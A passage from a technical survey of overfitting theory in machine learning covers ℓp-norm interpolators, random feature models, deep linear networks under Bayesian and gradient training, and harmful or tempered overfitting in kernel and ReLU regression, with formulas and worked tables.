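Some related parameterisations favour the interpolator with the smallest $\ell_p$ norm for some $p$ between 1 and 2. The $\ell_p$ norm is the $p$-th root of the sum of $|\theta_i|^p$, so it lies between the sparse and the Euclidean cases. Barzilai and Shamir give the current conditions for benign overfitting with these norms, for inputs that have independent sub-Gaussian components. Let $q$ be the number with $1/p+1/q=1$. For $k$ signal directions and about $d$ tail directions of equal variance $\epsilon$, overfitting is benign if $k$ is small compared with $n$ and, up to logarithms,

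$$\epsilon\,d^{2/q}\,k^{\max(2/p-1,\,0)}\;\ll\;n\;\ll\;d^{\min(2/q,\,1)}.$$

The right-hand inequality makes room for the noise, and it becomes very demanding as $p$ approaches 1:

| $p$ | 2 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $d$ must far exceed | $n$ | $n^{1.5}$ | $n^3$ | $n^{5.5}$ |
| For $n=100$ | 100 | 1,000 | 1 million | 100 billion |

The left-hand inequality protects the signal from shrinkage. For a fixed number of signal directions, it becomes easier to satisfy as $p$ falls, because the power of $d$ is smaller. Favouring sparsity therefore preserves more of the signal but requires many more weak inputs to absorb the noise. Above $p=2$, preserving the signal is the harder requirement. For $p=\infty$, the norm that Adam favours in some regimes, $\epsilon d^2$ must be small compared with $n$, whereas for $p=2$ only $\epsilon d$ must be.

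At $p=1$ the result depends on the distribution of the inputs because of the norm the tail needs to fit leftover errors. In the Euclidean case, the tail needs a squared norm of about $\|u\|^2/s_k$ to fit a vector $u$ of errors, whichever examples the errors fall on. Barzilai and Shamir proved that for $p>1$ a high-dimensional tail also makes the norm needed nearly the same in every direction of $u$, so the interpolator still acts like least squares on the signal inputs.

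When the input features are random signs, the $\ell_1$ norm needed to fit an error depends strongly on how the error is spread over the examples. Fitting an error of size 1 on a single example takes a norm of 1, since no feature is larger than 1. Fitting an error vector of the same length spread evenly over all the examples takes a norm of only about $1/\sqrt{2\log d}$, because among many random features some match the whole pattern unusually well. The $\ell_1$ interpolator therefore no longer behaves like least squares on the signal.

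Barzilai and Shamir illustrate the failure with 2,000 inputs of the form $\cos(jz)/j$, all computed from a single random number $z$. They fitted 75 noisy labels with mean $\cos(3z)$, which depends on only one of the inputs. Even with this sparse target, the minimum-$\ell_1$ interpolator predicted clearly worse than the interpolators with the smallest $\ell_2$ or $\ell_\infty$ norm.

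## What does extra width do?

Extra width mainly reduces the error that comes from random hidden weights. If the hidden layers stay at their starting values, this error is very large when the width is close to the number of training examples, and it shrinks as the width grows beyond that. If training adjusts every layer of a linear network, the error is much smaller. Whether it vanishes at large width depends on how the starting weights shrink as the network gets wider.

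### Three ways to have too many parameters

A model can have more inputs than training examples ($d>n$), more hidden units than examples ($m>n$), or more weights in total than examples. A linear network that trains all its layers can fit arbitrary labels only if $d\ge n$, whatever its width. A two-layer linear network with 50 inputs and 1,000 hidden units has 51,000 weights, or 510 per example if there are 100 examples. It still cannot fit arbitrary labels, because it computes a linear function of only 50 inputs.

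If training changes only the last layer, a linear network needs both $d\ge n$ and $m\ge n$ to interpolate. A ReLU network with a frozen hidden layer typically needs only $m\ge n$, because ReLU units can turn 50 inputs into 1,000 linearly independent features. Its width can therefore grow past the interpolation point while the inputs and the true function stay the same, which isn't possible in plain linear regression.

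### The peak where width matches sample size

A random feature model is a network whose hidden layers keep their random starting values, so only the last layer is trained. Mei and Montanari (2020), in *The generalization error of random features regression*, solved the two-layer case exactly in the proportional limit. They fitted the last layer by ridge regression and then let the penalty go to zero, which they conjecture gives the same excess risk as the minimum-norm interpolator.

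The table lists values of their formula for ReLU units with three examples per input dimension. The true function is linear with squared length $r^2=1$, and the noise variance is 0.2.

| $m/n$ | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 2 | 10 | $\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared bias | 0.88 | 0.62 | 1.63 | 1.48 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Variance | 0.02 | 0.20 | 1.80 | 2.06 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
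| Excess risk | 0.90 | 0.82 | 3.43 | 3.54 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.09 |

When $m<n$, the variance is $\sigma^2m/(n-m)$, as in ordinary least squares with $m$ inputs. It peaks at $m=n$ for much the same reason that it peaks at $d=n$ in plain regression. Some combinations of features barely vary across the training set, so the only last layer that fits the labels may have very large weights.

The second descent goes much lower than the first. Before the peak, the excess risk never falls below about 0.78. After the peak, it is already down to 0.44 with twice as many units as examples, and at very large width it is 0.09, slightly better than the 0.10 of ordinary least squares on the raw inputs. In plain regression with equal variances, by contrast, the best $d$ is always below $n$.

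The peak appears only with both a weak penalty and long training. Mei and Montanari found that with the best ridge penalty at each width, the error falls steadily as width grows. Bodin and Macris (2021), in *Model, sample, and epoch-wise descents*, tracked the error during training and found that the peak develops late, after a dip. Gradient flow fits each combination of features at a speed proportional to how much it varies over the training data. The combinations that barely vary, which need the enormous weights, are fitted last, so stopping early avoids them.

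### Is the peak bias or variance?

In plain regression, the peak at $d=n$ comes entirely from variance. In the table above, the squared bias also peaks, and Mei and Montanari proved that both the bias and the variance become infinite at $m=n$. The peak appears even when the labels contain no noise.

A frozen linear layer shows why. Zavatone-Veth, Tong and Pehlevan (2022), in *Contrasting random and learned features in deep Bayesian linear regression*, studied inputs of equal variance. When $n$ is below both $m$ and $d$, their formula for a frozen two-layer linear network, taken at the minimum-norm last layer, gives an excess risk of

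$$\underbrace{r^2\Big(1-\frac nd\Big)+\sigma^2\frac{n}{d-n}}_{\text{minimum-norm interpolator}}\;+\;\frac{n}{m-n}\underbrace{\Big[r^2\Big(1-\frac nd\Big)+\sigma^2\Big]}_{A}.$$

The first part does not depend on width. The second part comes from the random hidden weights, and it is infinite at $m=n$ even if $\sigma^2=0$. A linear network has the same second part when its last layer starts at zero and its first layer hardly moves.

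If we trained many such networks on the same data, each with its own frozen layer, and averaged their predictions, their null-space components would cancel by the same sign-flip argument as for random starts. This would leave the minimum-norm interpolator, which has no peak at $m=n$. So on the wide side, the peak comes entirely from the variation in predictions between networks with different hidden weights.

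Mei and Montanari count part of this scatter as bias because they redraw only the label noise and hold the hidden weights fixed. If "variance" also covers redrawing the weights, that part counts as variance instead. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues attribute such peaks to the interaction between random features and random training data, not to the weights alone.

### Why very wide random features do well

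For the kind of inputs Mei and Montanari study, a ReLU unit's output splits into a constant, a part linear in the input, and a remainder uncorrelated with both. The ratio of the linear part's variance to the remainder's, which we call $\chi$, is 2.75.

In a very wide network, the remainder plays the same role as the low-variance tail in benign overfitting. The remainders of different training inputs are nearly orthogonal across the hidden units, so they act as a built-in ridge penalty. The interpolator therefore predicts like ridge regression on the raw inputs, with a penalty of $d/(n\chi)$ per example, which is 0.12 in the table. Mei and Montanari call this self-induced regularization.

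This also explains when an explicit penalty helps. The best ridge penalty for inputs of equal variance is $d\sigma^2/(nr^2)$ per example. If $r^2/\sigma^2$ exceeds $\chi$, the built-in penalty is already larger than that, and any further penalty raises the excess risk. If it is below $\chi$, some extra penalty helps. Mei and Montanari give a more complicated formula for the threshold, but it simplifies to $r^2/\sigma^2=\chi$. (Their formal statement prints the two cases the wrong way round, while their text and plots have them right.)

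When $n$, $m$ and $d$ grow in proportion, a random feature model learns only the linear part of the true function, and the nonlinear part acts like label noise. Mei and Montanari simulated this with 300 examples in 100 dimensions and compared three targets. One was linear with noise of variance 0.5, and the other two were noiseless but contained a quadratic term of the same variance. The test errors were nearly identical. To learn the quadratic term, the width $m$ would have to approach $d^2$.

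### More frozen layers

In a linear network, each additional frozen layer of width $m$ increases the excess risk by the same amount, $An/(m-n)$, where $n$ is the number of examples. With 100 examples, 200 inputs, $r^2=\sigma^2=1$ and a width of 1,000, the minimum-norm interpolator has an excess risk of 1.5. Each frozen layer adds 0.17, so ten of them more than double it. The order of the layers doesn't affect the excess risk. If any layer is narrower than the input, the error peaks when $n$ equals the width of the narrowest layer.

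Nonlinear layers are more complicated because they also add a built-in penalty. *Deterministic equivalent and error universality of deep random features learning* (Schröder, Cui and colleagues, 2023) showed that a frozen nonlinear layer behaves like a frozen linear layer plus random noise. As $n$ grows, the error can then peak twice, first at $n=d$, where the linear part has just enough dimensions to fit the labels, and again at $n=m$, where the noise part does. More noise flattens the first peak and raises the second.

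Depth can raise or lower the effective noise, depending on the activation function. Schröder and colleagues compared networks with one to six frozen layers, each four times as wide as the input. With tanh units, the effective noise fell with depth, so deeper networks had a higher peak at $n=d$ and a lower one at $n=m$. With units that are linear up to a cut-off, the noise rose with depth, so the peak at $n=d$ fell and the one at $n=m$ rose. They proved their formula only for target functions that use the same hidden layers as the model. For other targets, it is a conjecture that matches their simulations.

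Schröder, Dmitriev and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Learning with Deep Structured (Random) Features*, extended the theory to hidden weights that are not independent, as in a trained network. They proved an error formula for ridge regression on a broad class of fixed feature maps. They also derived a formula for the feature covariance of deep networks in terms of the weights, and proved it for two layers.

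In one experiment, a three-layer ReLU network was trained on 1,400 synthetic examples with the same mean and covariance as images of handwritten digits. The hidden layers were then frozen and the last layer was refitted with varying amounts of data. According to the theory, random initial features can't beat the best ridge regression on the raw inputs. After 3,000 passes over the data, the trained features beat it at every sample size tested. The features were still effectively linear, but training had made the built-in penalty uneven, so it could be lighter in the directions that mattered.

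### Training every layer of a linear network

Training the hidden layers removes the peak at $m=n$ in linear networks. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues showed this with a Bayesian version of training, which is equivalent to drawing networks with random Gaussian weights and keeping only those that fit every training label. The excess risk is the average over the networks kept. For the frozen model, the same selection applies only to the last layer.

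Every linear network that fits the training data exactly has the minimum-norm interpolator $\hat\theta$ as its row-space component. Hanin and Zlokapa (2022) proved in *Bayesian Interpolation with Deep Linear Networks* that the null-space component points in a uniformly random direction, so the average predictor is $\hat\theta$ at any depth and width. Width and depth can change only the length of the null-space component.

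Let $S$ be the average squared length of the coefficient vector before the selection. With inputs of equal variance and $n<d$, the null-space component adds an amount $z$ to the excess risk, where $z$ solves

$$z^L=S\Big(1-\frac nd\Big)\Big[\Big(1-\frac nm\Big)z+\frac nm A\Big]^{L-1}.$$

Zavatone-Veth and colleagues derived this equation with the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from physics. The formula that Hanin and Zlokapa proved leads to the same equation.

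The next table gives the excess risk at each width for the earlier case of 100 examples and 200 inputs, now with two layers and $r^2=\sigma^2=S=1$.

| Hidden width $m$ | 90 | 110 | 200 | 1,000 | $\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen hidden layer | 14.5 | 16.5 | 3.25 | 2.12 | 2.00 |
| Both layers trained | 2.39 | 2.35 | 2.25 | 2.08 | 2.00 |

Narrow layers do little harm when they are trained, because a single hidden unit can represent any linear function. But a narrow frozen layer restricts the network to a few random directions.

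When the hidden layers are wide, training them makes little difference in this setting. The first correction to the infinite-width result, proportional to $(L-1)n/m$, is the same whether or not they are trained, and the two models differ only at order $(Ln/m)^2$. At a width of 1,000 the gap is 0.04. The benefit of training the hidden layers could easily go unnoticed in an experiment with wide linear networks that measured only the test error.

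### Which width is best?

Zavatone-Veth and colleagues conclude that a fully trained linear network should be either as wide or as narrow as possible. The equation for $z$ supports this. At infinite width, $z$ equals $S(1-n/d)$. As the network gets narrower or deeper, $z$ moves steadily towards $A$. Here $A$ is the squared length the null-space component would have if $\theta$ were as large per direction there as in the row space.

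If $S(1-n/d)$ is below $A$, wide and shallow networks are therefore best, as in the example. If it is above $A$, narrow and deep ones are best, and if the two are equal, neither width nor depth makes any difference. Label noise raises $A$, which favours width. (One line in the closing summary of Zavatone-Veth and colleagues reverses the effect of depth for large $S$, contrary to their own derivation.)

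A frozen network can perform best at an intermediate width. For example, if $S(1-n/d)$ is four times $A$, the best two-layer network has $m=2n$. This advantage applies to a single random draw of the last layer, because a narrower frozen layer shrinks the draw's oversized null-space component. Averaging over draws of the last layer gives the minimum-norm fit, for which more width always helps once $m>n$.

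In this Bayesian setting $z$ is never negative, so no width or depth beats the minimum-norm interpolator, whose excess risk is 1.5 in the example. Reducing $S$ helps far more than choosing a better width. For two layers of finite width and small $S$, $z$ shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt S$, the typical length of the starting vector. The balanced two-layer network under gradient flow had the same dependence on its starting length.

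### Depth times samples over width

Hanin and Zlokapa found that in wide, deep linear networks the separate values of depth, width and sample size stop mattering. Provided that $n$ and $L$ are large but much smaller than $m$, the excess risk depends on them only through the effective depth

$$\lambda=\frac{(L-1)\,n}{m},\qquad\text{with}\qquad z=S\Big(1-\frac nd\Big)\,e^{\lambda(A/z-1)}.$$

Twice as many hidden layers have the same effect on $\lambda$ as twice as many examples or half the width. With 100 examples and 1,000 units per layer, eleven weight layers give $\lambda=1$. In the running example, where the minimum-norm interpolator has an excess risk of 1.5, the totals are:

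| Effective depth $\lambda$ | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | $\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $z$ | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.93 | 1.36 | 1.50 |
| Excess risk | 2.00 | 2.08 | 2.43 | 2.86 | 3.00 |

Depth has an effect because the layers above the first multiply both the row-space and null-space components. If fitting the labels requires a long row-space component, the selected networks tend to have large later layers, which also lengthen the null-space component. In a one-layer model the two components are independent, so the labels give no information about the null-space component.

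Hanin and Zlokapa call the predictions at infinite depth optimal, which seems to contradict the table, but their criterion is the Bayesian evidence, the probability that the random networks assign to the training labels. They proved that for $S=1$ the evidence rises with $\lambda$, and that a very deep network with this generic prior matches a shallow network with $S$ tuned to the data. The improvement is in the spread of the predictions. If the labels have no noise and the inputs have equal variance, the null-space component ends up about as long as the part of the true coefficients that the data do not determine, so the spread is an accurate measure of uncertainty.

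Adding a vector of the right length but random direction doubles the squared error from the missing signal, so predicting with the mean still gives the lowest squared error. Label noise also worsens the estimate of the spread, because the fitted noise lengthens $\hat\theta$ and is mistaken for signal. In the example, $A$ is 1.5, but the missing signal has a squared length of only 0.5.

*Bayesian Inference with Deep Weakly Nonlinear Networks* (Hanin and Zlokapa, 2024) extended the calculation to activation functions that approach a straight line as depth grows. The extension is not fully rigorous and requires fewer examples than inputs.

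### Gradient descent and the scale of the output

The result of gradient descent depends on how the network's output scales with width, and it is not a random sample of networks. *Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2025) solves the dynamics of gradient descent for linear networks of any depth with random Gaussian initial weights. The solution holds in the proportional limit for a fixed number of training steps. The output is multiplied by $1/(m\gamma)$, where $m$ is the width and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the network learns features.

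At each training step, the test error is the label noise plus three terms. The bias is the error of the predictor averaged over random initializations and training sets. The limited-width variance comes from variation between random initializations and has a factor of $d/(m\gamma^2)$. The limited-data variance comes from variation between training sets and has a factor of $d/n$. The bias also depends on width and sample size, because both affect how fast the average predictor learns.

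Under mean-field scaling, $\gamma$ stays constant as the network widens. Before training, the output is a sum of $m$ random terms, which grows like $\sqrt m$, divided by $m\gamma$. The starting output therefore shrinks like $1/\sqrt m$, and the factor in front of the limited-width variance shrinks like its square, $1/m$. Under NTK scaling, $\gamma$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt m$, which cancels the $m$ in that factor, so extra width does not reduce the random starting function. Each weight also moves less as the network widens, so the network turns into a fixed linear model.

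If training reaches a perfect fit, the exact formula for a random first layer implies that the random start adds $\alpha^2\|A_1\|^2\,\mathrm{tr}((I-P)\Sigma)$ to the excess risk, where $A_1$ is the product of the later layers. With $\alpha$ held fixed, $\|A_1\|^2$ is of order $1/m$ under mean-field scaling, so very wide networks approach the minimum-norm interpolator. Under NTK scaling, $\|A_1\|^2$ stays of order one. An infinitely wide network is then linear regression from a random start, and training never changes the null-space component of that start. In the running example with $S=1$, the excess risk would be 1.5 under mean-field scaling and 2.0 under NTK scaling.

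In Bordelon and Pehlevan's training curves for networks with five weight layers, wider networks under mean-field scaling learned faster at the same learning rate, and the best learning rate was about the same at every width. Under NTK scaling, the best learning rate rose with width, and wider networks could train more slowly. An experiment that uses one learning rate for all widths under NTK scaling therefore cannot separate the effect of width from that of a badly chosen learning rate.

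They state that wider networks are always better when each training step uses fresh examples. When gradient descent reuses the same training set, test error can rise again late in training and can peak at some sample sizes. Most of their results concern the speed of learning, not the excess risk after a perfect fit.

The results for depth are about stability more than accuracy. In residual networks, each layer adds a correction to its input. When every correction was scaled by one over the square root of the depth, the training curves settled to a limit as layers were added, and the best learning rate hardly changed. Without that scaling, the best learning rate shifted by several orders of magnitude.

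Width and feature learning can also change how fast the error falls when input variances follow a power law. Suppose a lazily trained network's test error falls like $t^{-b}$ after $t$ steps on fresh data. Bordelon and Pehlevan found that very wide networks that learn features match this rate on easier tasks, where $b\ge1$. On harder tasks, where $b<1$, their error falls like $t^{-2b/(1+b)}$. When $b=0.5$, cutting the error tenfold takes these networks about 32 times as many steps, while a lazily trained network needs 100 times as many.

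One hidden layer is enough to get the faster rate, and adding more layers doesn't change it. Finite-width networks follow this rate only for a while before they slow down. *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) uses the same mean-field scaling to work out which features a single gradient step creates.

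## Do nonlinear networks also fit noise without harm?

Fitting noise usually harms a nonlinear network's predictions if the input dimension stays fixed. ReLU networks, and the kernels that describe them when they are very wide, tend to keep a positive excess risk however many noisy examples they fit. The harm shrinks as the input dimension grows. It can also vanish in a fixed dimension if the predictor fits the noise with spikes much narrower than the gaps between examples.

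### What the linear criterion predicts

In the lazy regime, a very wide ReLU network that starts from the zero function ends at the minimum-norm interpolator of its neural tangent kernel. A kernel has an expansion $K(x,x')=\sum_i\lambda_i\phi_i(x)\phi_i(x')$, where the eigenfunctions $\phi_i$ have mean square 1 and $\phi_i\phi_j$ averages to zero for $i\ne j$. The kernel interpolator is the minimum-norm linear interpolator on the features $\sqrt{\lambda_i}\,\phi_i(x)$, so the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ correspond to the input variances in linear regression.

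Mallinar and colleagues apply this to inputs on a $d$-dimensional surface such as a sphere, where the $i$-th eigenvalue of the ReLU tangent kernel decays like $i^{-a}$ with $a=1+1/d$. The eigenvalues of the Laplace kernel, $e^{-\|x-x'\|/w}$ with bandwidth $w$, decay at the same rate.

For such eigenvalues $r_k\approx k/(a-1)$, so the cut-off $k^*$ is about $(a-1)bn$. The other effective rank is $R_k\approx k(2a-1)/(a-1)^2$. The two variance terms then become

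$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{k^*}{n}+\frac{n}{R_{k^*}}\right)\approx\sigma^2(a-1)\left(b+\frac{1}{b(2a-1)}\right).$$

The sample size cancels, so more data doesn't reduce the harm from the noise. This suggests tempered overfitting, with an excess risk roughly proportional to $a-1$.

The more precise formula for linear regression, with its built-in penalty $\kappa$, gives the constant. With $\lambda_i=i^{-a}$, the equation for $\kappa$ is $\sum_i 1/(1+\kappa i^a)=n$. For large $n$ the penalty is small and the sum is close to an integral:

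$$n\approx\kappa^{-1/a}I,\qquad nv\approx\kappa^{-1/a}J,\qquad I=\int_0^\infty\frac{du}{1+u^a},\qquad J=\int_0^\infty\frac{du}{(1+u^a)^2}.$$

Integrating $I$ by parts gives $I=a(I-J)$, so $v=J/I=1-1/a$. The noise contributes $\sigma^2v/(1-v)$ to the excess risk, which is

$$(a-1)\,\sigma^2.$$

If the kernel can represent the true function, the bias vanishes because $\kappa$ goes to zero. Mallinar and colleagues obtained the same constant through a longer calculation, and they suspected that a shorter derivation existed because the constant was simple.

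For the ReLU tangent kernel and the Laplace kernel, $a-1=1/d$. The predicted excess risk is therefore $\sigma^2$ in one dimension, $0.1\sigma^2$ in ten and $0.01\sigma^2$ in a hundred. Kernels of this kind are never benign at a fixed dimension, but in high dimensions the excess risk may be too small to matter.

The Gaussian kernel, $e^{-\|x-x'\|^2/w^2}$, is much smoother than the Laplace kernel. Its eigenvalues fall like $e^{-i^{2/d}}$, faster than any power of $i$, so the same formula predicts catastrophic overfitting. Mallinar and colleagues tested the predictions for both kernels by fitting pure noise on spheres. As the sample size increased, the Laplace kernel's error settled at a constant, while the Gaussian kernel's error eventually grew. In higher dimensions, that growth began at larger sample sizes.

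### What kernels break, and what replaces the proof

This does not yet prove anything about kernels, because the linear theorem of Bartlett and colleagues requires independent features and kernel features aren't independent. Mallinar and colleagues avoid the problem by treating the eigenfunctions as if they were independent Gaussian variables, and they start from a formula derived with non-rigorous methods from statistical physics.

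The effect of fitting noise can be calculated in one dimension. According to the survey *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024), interpolation with the tangent kernel of a two-layer ReLU network on one-dimensional data is approximately linear interpolation between neighbouring points. The Laplace kernel approaches the same rule. If two neighbours have label noise $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$, the prediction at a fraction $t$ of the way between them contains the noise $(1-t)\varepsilon_1+t\varepsilon_2$. Its variance is $\sigma^2\big((1-t)^2+t^2\big)$, which averages $\tfrac23\sigma^2$ over $t$.

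The Gaussian shortcut gives $\sigma^2$, so it predicts the right type but overstates the constant by half. In a synthetic test with Gaussian eigenfunctions, the simulated errors closely matched the formula.

*Consistency of Interpolation with Laplace Kernels is a High-Dimensional Phenomenon* (Rakhlin and Zhai, 2018) proves that the excess risk of the minimum-norm interpolator stays above a positive constant in any fixed odd dimension, for every kernel width, even one chosen after seeing the data. If the kernel is much narrower than the gaps between examples, the predictor drops back towards zero between them and misses the signal. If the kernel is wider, the predictor is smooth enough that noise in the labels also affects predictions at nearby points.

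*Kernel interpolation in Sobolev spaces is not consistent in low dimensions* (Buchholz, 2022) extended this to the many kernels whose norm is equivalent to that of a Sobolev space $H^s$. This space contains the functions whose derivatives up to order $s$ have finite mean square ($s$ need not be a whole number), and its norm measures the size of those derivatives. The theorem covers $d/2<s<3d/4$, where the kernel's eigenvalues decay as $i^{-a}$ with $a=2s/d$ between 1 and 1.5. The Laplace kernel has $s=(d+1)/2$, so it falls in this range when $d\ge3$.

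*On the Inconsistency of Kernel Ridgeless Regression in Fixed Dimensions* (2022) shows that ridgeless regression with a kernel that depends only on $x-x'$ does not overfit benignly at any kernel bandwidth when the training inputs are fixed in advance instead of random.

These theorems are lower bounds, so they rule out benign overfitting but do not distinguish tempered from catastrophic overfitting. The evidence that overfitting is tempered for the Laplace and ReLU kernels still comes mostly from the power-law calculation, the one-dimensional case and simulations.

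### Why a smooth interpolator spreads the noise

With $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions, neighbours are typically about $n^{-1/d}$ apart. For ten thousand examples, this distance is about 0.01 in a unit square and about 0.4 in a ten-dimensional unit cube. An interpolator is wrong by $\varepsilon_i$ at the training input $x_i$. If it is smooth, it is also wrong throughout a ball around $x_i$ whose radius is comparable to the distance between neighbours. Each of these $n$ balls has volume of order $1/n$, so the predictor is wrong on a constant fraction of the input space at every sample size.

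*Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues, 2026) develops this argument into a full proof, which goes as follows for the space $H^s$.

1. Place a bump of radius $\delta\approx n^{-1/d}$ and height $y_i$ on each training input. Its $s$-th derivatives are of order $\delta^{-s}$ over a volume of order $\delta^d$, so its squared norm is of order $\delta^{d-2s}$. The $n$ bumps together interpolate the data with squared norm of order $n\cdot n^{(2s-d)/d}=n^{2s/d}$. The minimum-norm interpolator can't need more than this.
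2. A constant fraction of the examples have substantial noise and no neighbour much closer than the typical gap.
3. A function that changes by a fixed amount within a distance $\delta$ of a point must have squared norm of at least order $\delta^{d-2s}$ near that point. The total budget of $n^{2s/d}$ allows each of the $n$ examples only about $n^{2s/d-1}$. For most of them, then, $\delta$ can't be much smaller than $n^{-1/d}$, and the error around them fills a ball of volume of order $1/n$.

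The same argument shows that any interpolator whose norm is at most $\gamma$ times the minimum has excess risk of at least a constant times $\gamma^{-2d/(2s-d)}$. For the smoothness of the Laplace kernel in four dimensions, the exponent is $-8$, so doubling $\gamma$ lowers this bound by a factor of 256. The argument therefore doesn't rule out small excess risk for interpolators that are much rougher than necessary.

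Karhadkar and colleagues also cover norms that average other powers of the derivatives, for which interpolation is no longer a linear problem and kernel theory doesn't apply. Their result holds for a wide range of regression losses.

For mean-square derivatives the condition is again $d/2<s<3d/4$. The lower limit is a real boundary, because if $s$ were below $d/2$, the norm of a bump of fixed height would shrink towards zero as the bump narrowed, and an interpolator could fit the noise with thin spikes that added almost nothing to its norm. The upper limit seems to come from the method, since above $3d/4$ a few pairs of training inputs that lie very close together make the variance of the bumps' total squared norm infinite. There is little reason to expect smoother kernels to do better, since the Gaussian kernel, the smoothest here, does worse.

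The harm doesn't require an exact fit either. Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues (2023) showed in *Mind the spikes* that, in the same range of smoothness, a function has excess risk of at least a constant times $\sigma^2$ if its training error is below the noise variance by a fixed fraction and its norm is at most a constant times that of the minimum-norm interpolator. Kernel gradient flow from zero satisfies the norm condition at all times, and kernel ridge regression satisfies it for every penalty. Neither method can therefore fit even a tenth of the noise variance without lasting harm.

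Haas and colleagues extended the result to the tangent kernels of fully connected ReLU networks on part of a sphere, with $d\ge2$ and any fixed number of layers $L\ge2$. Adding layers doesn't make overfitting benign in the infinitely wide lazy limit. A similar theorem covers wide networks in which only the last layer is trained, for $L\ge3$ and $d\ge6$.

### Fitting noise with narrow spikes

Haas and colleagues then showed how to get benign overfitting in a fixed dimension. They add a small multiple $\rho$ of a very narrow kernel $k_{\text{spike}}$, whose width shrinks as $n$ grows, to a smooth kernel $k_{\text{smooth}}$. A version of the argument in *Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization* (Park, Blöbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) makes the mechanism easy to see.

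Suppose the narrow kernel equals 1 when its two inputs coincide and 0 when they are as far apart as two training inputs. Let $G$ be the matrix of smooth-kernel values between training inputs. The full kernel matrix is then $G+\rho I$, and the interpolator is

$$f(x)=\underbrace{k_{\text{smooth}}(x,X)\,c}_{\text{ridge regression}}+\underbrace{\rho\,k_{\text{spike}}(x,X)\,c}_{\text{spikes}},\qquad c=(G+\rho I)^{-1}y.$$

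The first part is exactly kernel ridge regression with penalty $\rho$, which learns the true function when the penalty suits the sample size. At the training inputs it predicts $Gc=y-\rho c$. The spikes have heights $\rho c$, so the two parts together fit $y$ exactly. The spikes are zero away from the training inputs. If the noise variance is 1 and the spikes together cover 1% of the input space, they add only about 0.01 to the excess risk.

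This construction deliberately reproduces the benign overfitting of linear regression. The smooth kernel supplies a few large eigenvalues, and the narrow one adds a very large number of small, nearly equal eigenvalues. A power-law spectrum lacks this tail. The penalty $\rho$ is the total variance of the tail. With suitable choices, the interpolator reaches the best possible rate of convergence for its smoothness class.

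The spikes remain, however. A narrow spike has a small area but steep sides. *Sobolev norm inconsistency of kernel interpolation* (2025) proves that minimum-norm interpolation with bounded kernels never converges in certain norms slightly stronger than mean squared error. Applications that need the slope of the fitted function as well as its value can't rely on such a predictor.

Haas and colleagues extended the narrow-kernel idea to networks by adding a tiny high-frequency sine wave to the ReLU activation. They proved consistency for the infinite-width kernel. The finite two-layer networks they trained on small, low-dimensional data sets fit the noisy labels and still predicted well. When they put the trained weights into a plain ReLU network, the spikes vanished and the smooth signal remained. Park and colleagues obtained benign overfitting with an unmodified ReLU by choosing the starting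 weights.

### ReLU networks in regression

The kernel results describe networks whose features barely change during training. For networks that learn features, the best-understood case has one-dimensional inputs. Joshi, Vardi and Srebro (2023), in *Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*, studied two-layer ReLU networks of unlimited width, with $n$ training inputs drawn uniformly from the interval between 0 and 1. Of the networks that fit the labels exactly, they analysed the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. This interpolator doesn't correspond to any kernel.

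Whether overfitting is tempered or catastrophic depends on how the error is measured. If the error is the average of $|f(x)-y|^q$, overfitting is tempered for $1\le q<2$, with a constant proportional to $1/(2-q)$, and catastrophic for $q\ge 2$, which includes squared error.

The smallest network can spike between training points because it uses few bends, whereas linear interpolation bends at almost every training point. The network sometimes extends the line through $x_1$ and $x_2$ beyond $x_2$, and the line through $x_3$ and $x_4$ back beyond $x_3$, until they meet. If $x_2$ and $x_3$ have higher labels than their outer neighbours, the two lines form a spike above them. For example, suppose the middle gap is 1, the outer gaps are 0.1, and $x_2$ and $x_3$ share a label that is 1 higher than their outer neighbours' labels. The lines then have slopes of 10 and $-10$, and they meet 5 units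 above the shared label.

More generally the spike's height is proportional to $\ell_2/\max(\ell_1,\ell_3)$, where $\ell_1,\ell_2,\ell_3$ are the three gaps. Its contribution to the error is about

$$\frac{\ell_2^{\,q+1}}{\max(\ell_1,\ell_3)^q}.$$

The probability that both outer gaps are shorter than a small number $t$ (in units of the typical gap) is of order $t^2$. The average contribution therefore behaves like $\int_0 t^{1-q}\,dt$ near zero, which is finite only for $q<2$ and diverges logarithmically at $q=2$. This suggests that overfitting is catastrophic for squared error, but that the error grows only about as fast as $\log n$, so going from a thousand examples to a million would roughly double it.

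With evenly spaced inputs all gaps are equal, the spikes stay small, and Joshi and colleagues proved that overfitting is tempered for every $q$. Catastrophic overfitting therefore requires irregular spacing as well as noise, and random sampling always produces irregular spacing. The tempered results for $q<2$ hold only with high probability. The average error over all training sets is infinite, because the two points nearest an end of the interval are occasionally almost on top of each other, and the network extends the line through them to that end. Under the definition of Mallinar and colleagues, which uses that average, even $q=1$ would count as catastrophic.

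The result also depends on exactly what training minimises. If the sum of squared weights leaves out the bias terms (the constant offset inside each unit), several functions reach the same minimum, including linear interpolation, which is tempered, and the spiky function. Having the smallest weights therefore doesn't determine the type of overfitting. It is also unclear whether gradient descent finds the smallest weights in regression with ReLU networks, although earlier experiments with gradient descent produced similar spikes.

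In higher dimensions the evidence is experimental. Mallinar and colleagues trained a ReLU network with layers of 500 units on inputs from a sphere in five dimensions. The true function was the constant 1, and the noise variance was also 1. The network showed tempered overfitting even though the target was constant. Its test error fell quickly to near the best possible value, began to rise when the training error dropped below the noise variance, and ended above the optimum at a level that hardly depended on the number of examples.

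| Regression result | Setting | Interpolator | Overfitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mallinar and colleagues | Eigenvalues $i^{-a}$, Gaussian features | Minimum norm | Tempered, excess $(a-1)\sigma^2$ |
| Rakhlin and Zhai | Fixed odd $d$, Laplace kernel of any width | Minimum norm | Not benign |
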